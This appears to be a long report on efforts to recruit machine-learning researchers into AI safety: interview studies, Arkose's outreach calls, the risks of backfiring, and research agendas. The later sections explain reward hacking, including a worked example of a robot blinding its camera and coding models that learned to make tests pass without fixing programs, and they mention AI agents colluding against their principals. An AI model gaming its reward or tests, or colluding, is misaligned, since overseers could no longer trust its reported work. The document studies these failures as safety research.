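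These are high figures for a single conversation with a stranger, and the 95% reply rate suggests that few people resented it. But a lasting effect on someone's beliefs need not be agreement. About 60% of the people who had not accepted the alignment argument reported one, compared with 45% of those who had. Some of the unconvinced may have just found the discussion interesting, and a yes-or-no answer cannot show whether anyone became more sceptical. A new action could also be anything from reading a paper to starting a research project.

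There was also no comparison group. Researchers who never spoke to Gates also saw new AI systems appear in those months and argued about them with colleagues, and some of them would have changed their minds too. Interviewees judged for themselves what the conversation had caused and reported this to Gates, who had conducted the conversation. Politeness alone could account for part of the 51%. It probably accounts for less of the 15%, since claiming to have done something new at work is more specific, but nobody checked those claims.

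The oddest result is that none of the 12 people who later reported a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven of them were among the 28 follow-up respondents who had said no to working on alignment, and the other five had given no answer to that question. None of the 11 follow-up respondents who had been potentially interested reported a new action.

With such small groups, this could be luck. If interest were unrelated to acting, all seven people who acted would still be among the uninterested about 8% of the time. Another possible explanation is that almost all of them had never heard of AI alignment before, so they may have had more to learn from the conversation than those who were already curious. Researchers who refuse to change fields can still add a safety test to an existing project, and those open to alignment research may do nothing if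 they have no specific question to work on. Either way, a recruiter who followed up only with the people who seemed keen would have missed everyone who reported doing something.

### What predicted sympathy, and what did not

Gates also wanted to know whether a recruiter could predict which researchers would be receptive. Gates and a colleague compared the answers with facts about each person, such as age, field, employer and publication record.

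People who expected AGI were more likely to accept both arguments. Nearly everyone who found the arguments valid also expected AGI, though many who expected AGI still rejected them. This makes sense because someone who thinks such systems are impossible has little reason to worry about their goals. The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable naming existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

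Researchers at better-ranked universities were also more sympathetic. The correlation between a university's standing and accepting both arguments was 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, based on 67 people. Researchers who accepted the arguments also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. If these patterns are real, they matter for recruitment because they contradict the idea that only marginal researchers take the risks seriously.

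But Gates and the colleague did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. In one version of the analysis, they compared 12 measures of people's answers with 31 personal characteristics, which gives 372 pairs. Even if none of those pairs were related, about 19 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, and 17 did. University rank was the strongest result in that version, but chance alone would produce a result nearly as strong among 372 unrelated pairs. Gates warned readers to interpret the figures cautiously and described the differences between fields, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning, as too chaotic to trust.

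Another weakness in the data is that nobody checked how all the answers were categorized. One person who had not conducted the interviews categorized most of them, and Gates corrected some. When a researcher calls an argument valid early in the hour and invalid later, the result depends heavily on how the person reading the transcript classifies each remark.

Neither sympathy nor expectations about AGI usefully predicted whether the interview would have an effect months later. Those who accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs but more likely to report a new action (19%, against about 9% of the rest). Both results were reversed for the argument about instrumental incentives. The two questions are similar, so these opposite differences are probably noise.

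Towards the end of some interviews, Gates asked whether the person had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of the 58 who answered said yes. These people were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect half a year later. The correlation was 0.49 and remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. None of the 19 people who had said no and answered the follow-up reported a new action. Gates had avoided asking people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, which inflates the 24 out of 58. Part of the correlation may also reflect a habit of telling Gates pleasant things. Still, the question is quick to ask at the end of a conversation, and the answer is a better guide to lasting effects than anything a recruiter could find on a researcher's website.

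### Liking a text and being moved by it

After the interviews, Gates and another colleague ran a pilot study of introductions to AI safety. About 28 authors from the main machine-learning conferences read or watched the same eight introductions in a set order and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers' favourite was the opening essay in a series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems can change in kind as they grow. Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, who worked on language models, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a foundation that funds AI safety, ranked near the bottom with her explanation of why alignment could be hard with modern methods. A talk on existential risk by the philosopher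 Joe Carlsmith ranked last, though people already in the safety field thought highly of both his talk and Cotra's explanation.

Readers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. Gates and the colleague concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by their peers. Length does not explain the ranking, since the excerpt from Gates's talk ran for 48 minutes and the one from Carlsmith's for 37. The fixed order might explain some of it, because readers' reactions to each text depend on what they have already read. Gates also helped to run the study and gave one of the best-liked talks, although the ratings came from the readers.

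Critics of the study raised the more basic problem that the best-liked text may also have been the least controversial. Steinhardt's essays made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment, whereas the two least popular pieces were the most direct. One critic guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would come away from Gates's talk at least knowing that alignment was a real field. The critics thought Gates should have asked readers how much each text had changed their minds. The organisers accepted that the texts differed in content as well as style.

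A defender of the gentler approach thought that an uncontroversial text could get researchers thinking about related questions, so that a year later they would be more receptive to the stronger arguments or might have reached them on their own. Another participant found this alarming, arguing that choosing arguments because they are persuasive rather than true will recruit people who reason badly and are unlikely to do useful alignment research. The defender replied that everything in the gentle version should also be true, and that suggesting a subject leaves readers freer to disagree than pushing them to a conclusion. A researcher who wants to make models more reliable may not need to believe that AI could cause extinction to do good work. But if the most important problems appear only in systems more capable than their supervisors, researchers who never think about such systems will tend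 to work on other problems.

Severin Field later ran the kind of test the critics had wanted. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field used an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, turned nine of them into statements, and asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with each. Each expert then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology: a well-known essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a passage by Russell. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

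Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their opinions more than the others did. Concern rose slightly overall, but too little to rule out chance. Responses to Aschenbrenner's scenario resembled those to the magazine article. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a much weaker attempt at persuasion than an hour with Gates. Even so, the result supports the critics' distinction between approving of a text and being persuaded by it.

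### Conversations in universities

A doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen, in Germany, reached similar conclusions after talking about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics over several years before the release of ChatGPT. Some of these conversations were long, and others were brief exchanges beside a poster at a gathering of European doctoral students. Nobody recorded or counted the responses, so the account relies on the student's memory. Unlike an interview study, however, it covers what happens when a colleague brings up the subject.

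Most people were more open than the student had expected. They accepted that there was a problem and asked what they could do. They also corrected weak steps in the student's reasoning and pointed to existing academic work, such as research on making models robust, that safety researchers risked reinventing. But they were less likely to take the student seriously if the student opened with human extinction. Those who could not picture how AI would cause this tended to suspect attention-seeking. People responded better to a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing inside a neural network, or to the question of what might go wrong if language models kept improving for ten years and people still did not understand them.

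Like many of Gates's interviewees, the academics found deliberate misuse more plausible than accidental harm. They could easily imagine a government using AI for surveillance, but the idea of a system with unintended goals conflicted with their strong intuition that AI is a tool that does what people want. Several confused AI safety with fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars. After some discussion, the academics usually agreed that unintended harm was less far-fetched than it had sounded.

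The student found that even academics who thought AI safety a very serious problem, and knew they could contribute, rarely changed their research. This was not irrational, because doctoral students need publications to get their next job, and working in a young field without established journals or sympathetic reviewers puts that at risk. Many preferred to describe their existing projects in terms of safety. The student came to see that demanding people drop their research for alignment seemed unreasonable to them, and instead suggested safety topics close to their existing work. People who trained systems with rewards could study how to design rewards or infer goals from behaviour, and people who worked on neural networks could study what happens inside them.

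The student also stopped trying to convince anyone, and aimed instead to explain why some people consider the problem important, describe a few ways into it and leave the decision to the listener. This made it easier to take criticism seriously, and conversations no longer felt like failures when nobody changed career. Some people did enter AI safety after talking with the student, though the account gives no number. Academics who stay where they are can still matter, because they review papers, teach students and advise on funding.

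The student found senior people the hardest to interest and offered several possible reasons, including the status professors derive from their current field, their memory of earlier waves of hype, and the awkwardness of a junior colleague telling them what matters. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, age made little difference, and researchers with stronger publication records were, if anything, more sympathetic. The student had spoken to only a handful of professors and Gates to 15, so neither account settles how established researchers respond.

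Another academic, who had discussed the subject with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, added that politics affects which risks people find convincing. Colleagues on the left responded more to bias and unemployment, and libertarians responded more to censorship and military misuse. Behavioural scientists were often excited to hear that AI should follow human values, since many of them study human values. When they asked whether alignment researchers would want to work with them, the answer was probably not, because they would need machine-learning skills.

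### What has changed since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after Gates's follow-up. Some of the conditions that limited sympathy in those interviews have since changed, including how soon researchers expect AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compared forecasts that conference authors made in 2022 and 2023. The date by which they gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in that one year. If expecting AGI makes people more willing to consider the risks, recruiters should have found a larger receptive audience after 2022.

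More researchers have also heard of AI alignment. In 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. In Field's survey, published in January 2025, 70% of the academics knew at least a little about it. Only one in ten people answered Field's survey, which was about AI safety, so part of the difference may come from who chose to take part. Respondents' knowledge was also limited. The 21% reported earlier for "instrumental convergence" knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

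At NeurIPS in December 2024, one of the profession's largest gatherings, an attendee asked 38 people in the conference hall what the letters AGI stood for, and only 24 could say. Sceptics of this informal test suspected that some of the other 14 disliked the term and were pretending not to know, but the attendee thought most of them were confused.

The objections from 2022 have persisted too. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. In the same survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, but more than three-quarters wanted technical researchers to be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to attend to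 it, but a recruiter who heard only the second view would expect too much.

A stronger belief in AGI does not necessarily help recruitment either. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers considered AGI inevitable, and that this group was much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The group was also more worried about existential risk, although few of them ranked it first. Convincing researchers that AGI is coming could therefore make them more enthusiastic about capability work. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, and the share was similar in industry and universities.

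In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. If the lower figure held for all 2,778 respondents, more than 1,000 of them were this concerned. Two years later, the whole field had only about 600 technical safety researchers, so a shortage of worried researchers was probably no longer the main limit on recruitment. The majority that favoured a slowdown by November 2026 is further evidence of this.

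Social pressure now differs sharply between workplaces. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, every interviewee from a frontier AI company described regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve themselves. One company researcher said leaders brought up the dangers unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and a doctoral student said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewees suggested that people with strong beliefs about AGI leave universities for the companies, which would widen the gap. Sceptics added that companies have a motive to exaggerate because they want to impress investors.

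Recruiters therefore face different obstacles in academia and in companies. A young academic may still need to hear the argument, and may also need a publishable question and some assurance that colleagues will not laugh. The company researchers in these interviews already knew the argument, sometimes from their own managers, and had stayed in their jobs.

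## Approaching experienced researchers directly, and how it can backfire

Outsiders have trouble helping researchers who already hear about the risks from their own managers. In 2022, Gates considered supporting efforts inside OpenAI and DeepMind to interest more of their staff in safety, but concluded that these efforts mostly needed insiders (Gates, 2023, *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*). Gates focused instead on people who publish at machine-learning conferences, and founded Arkose, a nonprofit that emailed them and offered each a private call about getting into safety research. Arkose's records are the main evidence on what this kind of outreach achieves.

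### From a list of authors to a call

Arkose grew out of a project that Gates launched in July 2022, mainly with money from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's collapse that November ended Gates's plans to expand. In the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed a grant of $683,000 to Arkose. The calls began that December.

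Arkose built a database of researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences. In late 2023 its staff ranked these researchers by how likely they seemed to be interested, and emailed the most promising first. Arkose sent 200 to 500 emails a week, and 2.3% of recipients responded. The emails were nearly identical, with small changes based on details such as whether the recipient worked at a university or a company.

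Those rates imply roughly 5 to 12 responses a week. But over about a year and a half, the emails led to 179 calls, or around two a week. Either many people who responded never had a call, or Arkose did not send emails at that pace throughout.

Arkose described its audience as mid-career, but this included doctoral students as well as professors and industry engineers. After each call, staff noted how much the person had known about AI safety beforehand. Arkose reported that 46% of the people who came through email had known nothing about it and another 25% were largely unfamiliar with it. The other 132 of the 311 callers had applied on their own or been referred, for example by 80,000 Hours or the research training programme MATS, and generally knew more.

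Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* advertised calls of 30 to 45 minutes. They lasted 37 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 79. The Arkose caller first explained to a newcomer why AI might cause large-scale harm, then discussed safety research close to the newcomer's work, and finished with specific jobs, grants or courses.

Academics did not always want career coaching. Arkose found it useful to stress to them that safety research was a serious field, which leading conferences published and funders paid for. Arkose also often told professors about open grants. This addressed the practical worries that had kept many sympathetic academics from changing their research.

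Only 4% of people had a second or third call, so most of the later help came by email. Arkose offered support for six months, and 114 people set themselves goals and agreed to check-ins. It also kept a list of 41 safety experts and could introduce people to those with matching interests. In an early check six weeks after these introductions, nine of the 14 people who answered had spoken to the expert, and all nine rated the connection as valuable or extremely valuable.

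In mid-2024, Gates handed the daily work to Victoria Brook, who had worked for several small field-building organisations. Among people who gave feedback, 76% of those who spoke with Brook said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% of those who spoke with Gates. Brook's figure is based on only 38 people, but it suggests that the calls' effect did not depend on one unusually persuasive person.

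After the change, the response rate to the emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. Arkose attributed this partly to having already written to the best prospects. It had named a shortage of suitable people as one of the main ways the project could fail. The other explanation was that Brook lived in Britain, so researchers in the United States had to book calls in their morning. Email produced 66% of the first 223 calls but only 58% of the final total.

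### What the 78% figure means

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 people. It asked them for feedback straight after their first call, and 52% responded. Of those, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call.

The share of people who felt helped is 41% if nobody who skipped the form felt helped, and 78% if they felt helped at the same rate as those who filled it in. The true share is probably between the two, because people who enjoyed a conversation are more likely to fill in a form about it.

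The cost of each reported acceleration depends on the same assumption. When Arkose sought funding for another year, it expected to spend $300,000 on about 300 calls, or $1,000 a call. Its 311 earlier calls probably cost more, at about $2,200 each if the whole $683,000 grant is counted, although the grant also paid for a website and for work before the calls began.

| Cost of one call | Cost per acceleration if 78% of all callers benefited | Cost per acceleration if only the 41% who reported it benefited |
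|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Arkose's projection) | $1,280 | $2,470 |
| $2,200 (the 2023 grant divided by all calls) | $2,800 | $5,400 |

Whether these prices are good depends on what work the person does sooner as a result. By late 2024, 115 people had given feedback on their call, and the most common estimate, chosen by 42, was that it had sped them up by one to three months. Three others said the call had changed their direction too much for them to estimate a number.

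Two professors could truthfully report that a call sped them up by two months, even if it changed far more for one than for the other. If one starts full-time safety research two months earlier, even $5,400 would be cheap, since Arkose's *AI Safety Call Specialist (9-month fixed term)*, an advert for a job making these calls, offered at least $6,250 for each month of work. If the other reads a few papers in April instead of June, the money has bought very little.

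People also had to guess what they would have done without the call. Someone who had never heard of AI safety an hour earlier can hardly know when, if ever, they would otherwise have become involved. Someone already applying for safety jobs can guess better, but probably needed the call less. Arkose concluded that much of the difference it made, compared with what would have happened anyway, came from the people it had emailed. Everyone also answered immediately after a friendly conversation, so the feedback reflected what they hoped to do more than what they did.

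Arkose sent another form six months later, which is a better test. By late 2024, 12 people had answered it. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Those three are a quarter of the people who answered, but just over 1% of the 223 who had received a call by then, some too recently to have been sent the form. The true rate could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

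Arkose never published how many people changed careers. When a reader asked about this after the closure announcement, Arkose replied that caution about privacy made it hard to share specific successes, and posted a chart of the six-month answers instead. Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual stories, but a count of transitions among 311 people would have identified hardly anyone. Arkose offered more of its analysis to people who wrote to ask for it, so potential donors may have seen better evidence than the public.

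### Why Arkose closed

In May 2025, Arkose (2025) warned that it might have to close within weeks. It asked for $200,000, which together with its remaining money would pay for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. According to Arkose, several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard, but none had agreed to fund it.

The appeal failed. Over the previous year, Arkose had applied to every major funder interested in AI safety field-building and to several smaller ones. The funders gave little feedback and often none, so Arkose's staff did not know what to change. They decided to close rather than redesign the work around guesses about what funders wanted.

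Funders have not publicly explained their reasons for the decision. They may have had better uses for the money, or too few staff to study the application properly. A general shortage of money does not explain it, because in 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave AI safety over 2,000 times what Arkose was asking for.

Arkose's earlier funding request suggests that a single call, however well handled, might not be enough to make an established researcher change direction. It also suggests that the field might already have enough researchers, with many people competing for the best jobs and grants. Arkose replied that the field might still lack highly talented researchers, so approaching senior people would still be worthwhile in that case.

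When a reader asked why funders had turned Arkose down despite positive feedback, its staff guessed that funders may have feared poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety. The staff stressed that this was only a guess and that other factors probably mattered too.

### How an approach can backfire

An approach backfires when it leaves a researcher less willing to consider safety work than before. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, described an obvious way this can happen. An activist tells a capability researcher that they are hastening the apocalypse, and the researcher tells the activist to go away. When someone else later makes a better case, the researcher assumes they have heard it before and stops listening. The activist may never find out, because this happens in the researcher's conversations with other advocates.

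Byrnes therefore wanted advocates to treat capability researchers as future allies, write good explanations, argue in good faith when the subject comes up, and keep doing research that might make the case for danger more rigorous. Byrnes acknowledged that some reasonable people have studied all the arguments and still put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, so a recruiter should not assume that anyone who disagrees is uninformed. Blunt criticism may do less harm when the listener already accepts the danger, which Byrnes thought was probably why the conversation with EleutherAI had gone well.

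Even a polite approach may backfire. A critic of the 2022 plan to recruit every capability researcher feared that researchers would find an organised campaign of private conversations strange or even unethical if it aimed to win them over to a fixed position. Those who remained unconvinced might also dismiss the risks more confidently.

This objection partly applied to Arkose. It offered people support, but nearly half of those who came through email knew nothing about AI safety, and their calls began with reasons to worry about AI. However, Arkose stated its mission publicly, and its job advert asked for callers who were comfortable exploring other points of view. It also chose to grow slowly, partly because it did not want experienced researchers to see AI safety as a field of juniors and amateurs.

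Some newer proposals seem more likely to cause offence. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) recommends weekend workshops for mid-career professionals, whose goal is simply that participants leave wanting to join the field. It advises organisers to leave out the field's internal disagreements, which motivated participants can learn about later. A commenter doubted that most people would properly understand the other perspectives without help. Experienced researchers are used to judging a field by its disputes, and they might reasonably feel manipulated if they later found out that the organisers had left these out.

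### How often approaches backfire

Hardly anyone has measured how often direct approaches backfire. The most direct evidence comes from Gates's pilot study of introductory texts, in which 28 researchers spent about five hours reading and answering questions. Afterwards, according to Gates, two seemed "actively aggravated" with AI alignment, two seemed highly interested and six seemed fairly interested. Gates thought the ratio was "not great" and wanted better results before running the study on a larger scale.

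With only 28 people, the true share who would react this badly could be from about 1% to 24%. The organisers judged how people felt from their responses, and nobody checked whether the annoyance lasted. Five hours of assigned reading may also irritate people more than half an hour of conversation.

The 95% reply rate to Gates's follow-up email after the 2022 interviews is more reassuring, because people who felt tricked or lectured would probably have ignored the email. But Gates had paid the interviewees and had mostly asked for their opinions, which is more pleasant than hearing that you should change your research. A person can also politely answer the email's two short questions while thinking AI safety is nonsense.

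80,000 Hours has seen field-building go wrong but considers this much rarer than success. It thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. People also tend to notice when advice does not suit them. However, it acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It also warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

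That warning matters for established capability researchers, who fit the description well. Most people whom 80,000 Hours advises sought out its advice, whereas Arkose wrote to strangers. A field-building organisation also has an interest in believing that its mistakes do little damage, though it has far more experience of these conversations than most of its critics.

The largest gap in the evidence is how Arkose's emails affected the people who ignored them, because nobody has asked them. About 23 of every 1,000 recipients responded. Even if all 23 had a call, only about nine would have reported an acceleration, at the 41% rate. If the email put off just 1% of recipients, that would be ten of every 1,000. Most researchers probably delete such a message and forget it, so the harm to each of them would be slight, but a small harm spread over thousands of people is easy to miss.

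A recruiter could test the benefits of calls more cheaply by using a waiting list. Of 200 people who ask for a call, a random half could have one immediately and the rest six months later. Just before the second group's calls, the recruiter would ask everyone what safety work they had done and what they thought of the field. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the calls changed anything and whether they put some people off. Measuring the effect of the emails on people who never responded would require a separate survey of researchers who did and did not receive one.

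### Warnings that encourage a race

A warning can also backfire when the listener accepts only part of it. Advocates say that AI may become extremely powerful and nobody yet knows how to control it. An ambitious or reckless person may believe the first part, ignore the second and decide to build powerful AI before anyone else does. The critic of the grand strategy cited this risk as a reason not to explain the importance of AI to very large numbers of people.

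The attitude the critic feared has since become common, according to *Against racing to AGI* by Leonard Dung and a co-author. They describe the view that major actors, especially powerful nations, should speed up AI development out of self-interest to reach AGI before their competitors. They argue that it underestimates the risks, overestimates what the winner would gain and neglects the alternatives to racing.

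It is much harder to show that safety advocates caused the race. 80,000 Hours reports that some critics blame the safety field for speeding up AI progress by drawing attention to AI's economic potential. But companies and governments would have noticed that potential once chatbots became successful products, even without warnings about extinction. Early warnings may have started the race sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

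The danger also depends on who is listening. One very rich listener can have more influence than hundreds of engineers, as Elon Musk's part in founding OpenAI shows. Engineers at frontier AI companies already believe in the technology and are building it. A 2022 essay in favour of approaching them counted this as an advantage, since a recruiter could hardly draw them into work they were already doing.

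Newcomers are a harder case. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* proposed retreats and fellowships for exceptionally talented people, but called the risk of adding to capability research significant. A brilliant mathematician who had never considered AI might find the technology more exciting than the safety problem. Many of the people Arkose emailed were between these extremes. They already worked in machine learning but had not thought much about where it might lead.

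### Who does this work now

No organisation appears to have taken over Arkose's work. When it closed, a commenter said they knew of nobody else filling the same role, and Arkose offered to advise anyone who wanted to try. By then Gates had moved to the safety nonprofit FAR.AI and worked there on events and workshops.

Several programmes in 2026 serve experienced professionals, but most wait for people to come to them. Lateral Workshop announced a three-day event in Berkeley for September 2026, with travel and accommodation paid. It sought people with skills such as running large organisations, cybersecurity or government work. Applicants had to know about AI safety already and be able to explain their concerns about serious risks.

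Lateral Workshop received over 700 applications and rejected most of them, even after expanding the event. The most common weakness was that applicants had not absorbed the field's priorities. Plenty of experienced people are therefore willing to consider a move, but many still lack the basic introduction that Arkose gave. Nearly half of the people Arkose reached by email would not have met Lateral's entry requirements.

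Praxis, another project from the same summer, came closer to Arkose's method. Its organisers used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past two decades and invited them directly to a weekend about AI safety. Generator Residency's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reported that 40 were expected, with the hope that they would be "convinced by" the cause. The residency, a three-month programme for people who want to organise and support safety work, also listed projects for managers, students and founders, but none of them set out to approach established capability researchers.

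*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests inviting mathematicians and physicists in the same way as the debaters. It says invitations would probably not be enough, because the usual next step is a fellowship for people early in their careers. An established professional would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme, with no guarantee of work afterwards.

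## Research problems, fellowships and money that make a move possible

A researcher who wants to try safety work needs a problem that fits their skills, somewhere to publish, someone to learn from and an income. It also helps if colleagues respect the choice. Over the past ten years, people in the safety field have tried to provide all of these, starting with the problems.

### Turning worries into machine-learning tasks

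In the mid-2010s, much of the public discussion about AI accidents concerned superintelligent systems, which nobody could run experiments on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that scenarios about such systems were unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative. They described five kinds of problem that the designers of a fictional office-cleaning robot might face.

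A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because people can't check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). It might push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested solutions and experiments that a researcher could start with.

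"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turns an everyday worry about side effects into a mathematical question that researchers can work on without having any opinion about superintelligence. Designers cannot list every vase a robot might break, so they might penalise it for any change to its surroundings. The simplest penalty is the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its original state, *s*₀. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. "Nothing" is still hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

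*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark and describes some research on side effects. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments, includes a task in which an agent should reach its destination without making irreversible changes. Another group prevented some side effects with a method that treats the designer's stated reward as incomplete.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave a longer list than the 2016 paper. It covered robustness to rare events and attacks, monitoring for hazards, alignment, and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both papers, and machine-learning researchers liked their writing in Gates's reading study. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that monitoring and systemic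 effects widened the scope beyond the 2016 list.

A wider scope for safety work lets more researchers find a problem close to their existing work. For example, developers often use one neural network to score another system's behaviour during training, and the system may learn to exploit the scorer's errors. Someone who studies attacks on image classifiers can look for those errors before the system exploits them. A security researcher can plant a hidden fault in a model and test whether colleagues' methods detect it.

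The disadvantage is that researchers can more easily relabel a project as safety work without changing it. Hendrycks and colleagues define the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. One of their topics is calibration, which companies already have commercial reasons to want. If a model is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days when it gives a 70% chance of rain. They tried to limit the relabeling problem by concentrating on cases where greater capabilities would make systems less safe, or where the difficulty was likely to grow during the 2020s.

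Both papers gave specific questions to sympathetic academics whose practical objection was that they had none to work on. Nobody appears to have counted how many researchers either paper brought into safety work.

### How a reinforcement-learning researcher could start

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and gradually learns to earn more of it. A researcher who trains such agents already has the tools to study reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues suggest building on the earlier idea of a "delusion box", a simulated device that lets an agent change its own observations.

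Suppose a simulated robot has to clean a room with ten messes. At every time step, it loses one point for each mess its camera shows. The robot needs five steps to clean a mess, and five steps to reach a box in the corner that blanks out the camera. If it cleans the room, it loses 5 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 275 points. If it goes to the box, it loses only 5 × 10 = 50 points, but all ten messes remain.

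An ordinary learning algorithm that tries both options will learn to choose the box. The researcher therefore records how many messes the robot cleans as well as the reward. If the reward rises while the room stays dirty, the robot is hacking its reward.

The next step is to test a remedy. Amodei and colleagues list about ten, including capping the total reward and combining several reward signals. A cap would not help much, because it cannot stop a robot from looking away from dirt. Adding a second camera, mounted on the ceiling, might help. If the robot receives the lower of the two cameras' scores, it loses 10 × 100 = 1,000 points over 100 steps by going to the box, but still loses only 275 by cleaning. The robot should now learn to clean.

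Success in one room proves little, because the researcher chose the remedy knowing about the box, and the remedy would fail if the robot could cover both cameras. Amodei and colleagues wanted environments where opportunities for self-deception arise naturally, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can distort the light around it. They also wanted learning methods that keep working across many such environments. The researcher could publish the environments first and a method later, without changing jobs or fields.

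Ten years later, researchers can study reward hacking in systems that people use, rather than illustrate it with an imaginary robot. Some language models trained to write software have learned to make the tests pass without fixing the program.

### An invitation to mathematicians

Safety researchers have also written problems for people outside machine learning. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out eight open problems for mathematicians with no experience in the field. It groups the problems by branch of mathematics so that readers can find their own. Levine says the purpose is to recruit mathematicians.

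The problem for logicians concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In this version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

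Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that the two FairBots will cooperate. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if statement φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove that if a proof of φ exists, each program will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, φ is then provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

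Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how long a proof they must be able to consider before they are certain to cooperate. The answer could matter if AI agents start making agreements with one another, because agents that can inspect each other's code could also collude against the people they work for. But current AI agents are neural networks that do not choose actions by searching for proofs, so a mathematician could solve the problem without making any of them safer.

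Another of the eight problems is closer to current systems. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a video-game level, and it learned to move right rather than look for the coin. Levine asks how likely a small neural network is to learn the wrong rule if the coin's position varies in some fraction of the training episodes. Mathematicians know the answer for linear systems, which are the simplest, but not for a network with even two hidden neurons.

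AI systems helped produce these problems. In July 2026, an AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in a single night. Levine then asked another model to check which were really unsolved, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The checking model also found a gap in a published proof about FairBots that search for proofs of limited length, and the proof's author corrected one of the theorem's assumptions.

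In 2016, only experienced researchers could write a good list of research problems. Such lists are now easy to produce, but a newcomer still needs to know which problems are worth several years of work.

### Meetings, courses and mentors

A mentor or a well-informed colleague can help with that. Established researchers can find one most easily at short meetings. FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Gates now works, runs Alignment Workshops and has held several alongside the main machine-learning conferences, when many researchers are already in town. 80,000 Hours describes them as places where people learn about AI safety, meet possible collaborators and start projects. A professor can attend without taking leave, and may find that people they respect are already working on the subject.

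Publishing safety research has also become less of an obstacle than it was before ChatGPT, when it was a common worry among academics. According to 80,000 Hours, safety research now appears regularly at leading conferences such as NeurIPS. Topics that reviewers already recognise, such as monitoring or robustness, will probably benefit more than speculative work.

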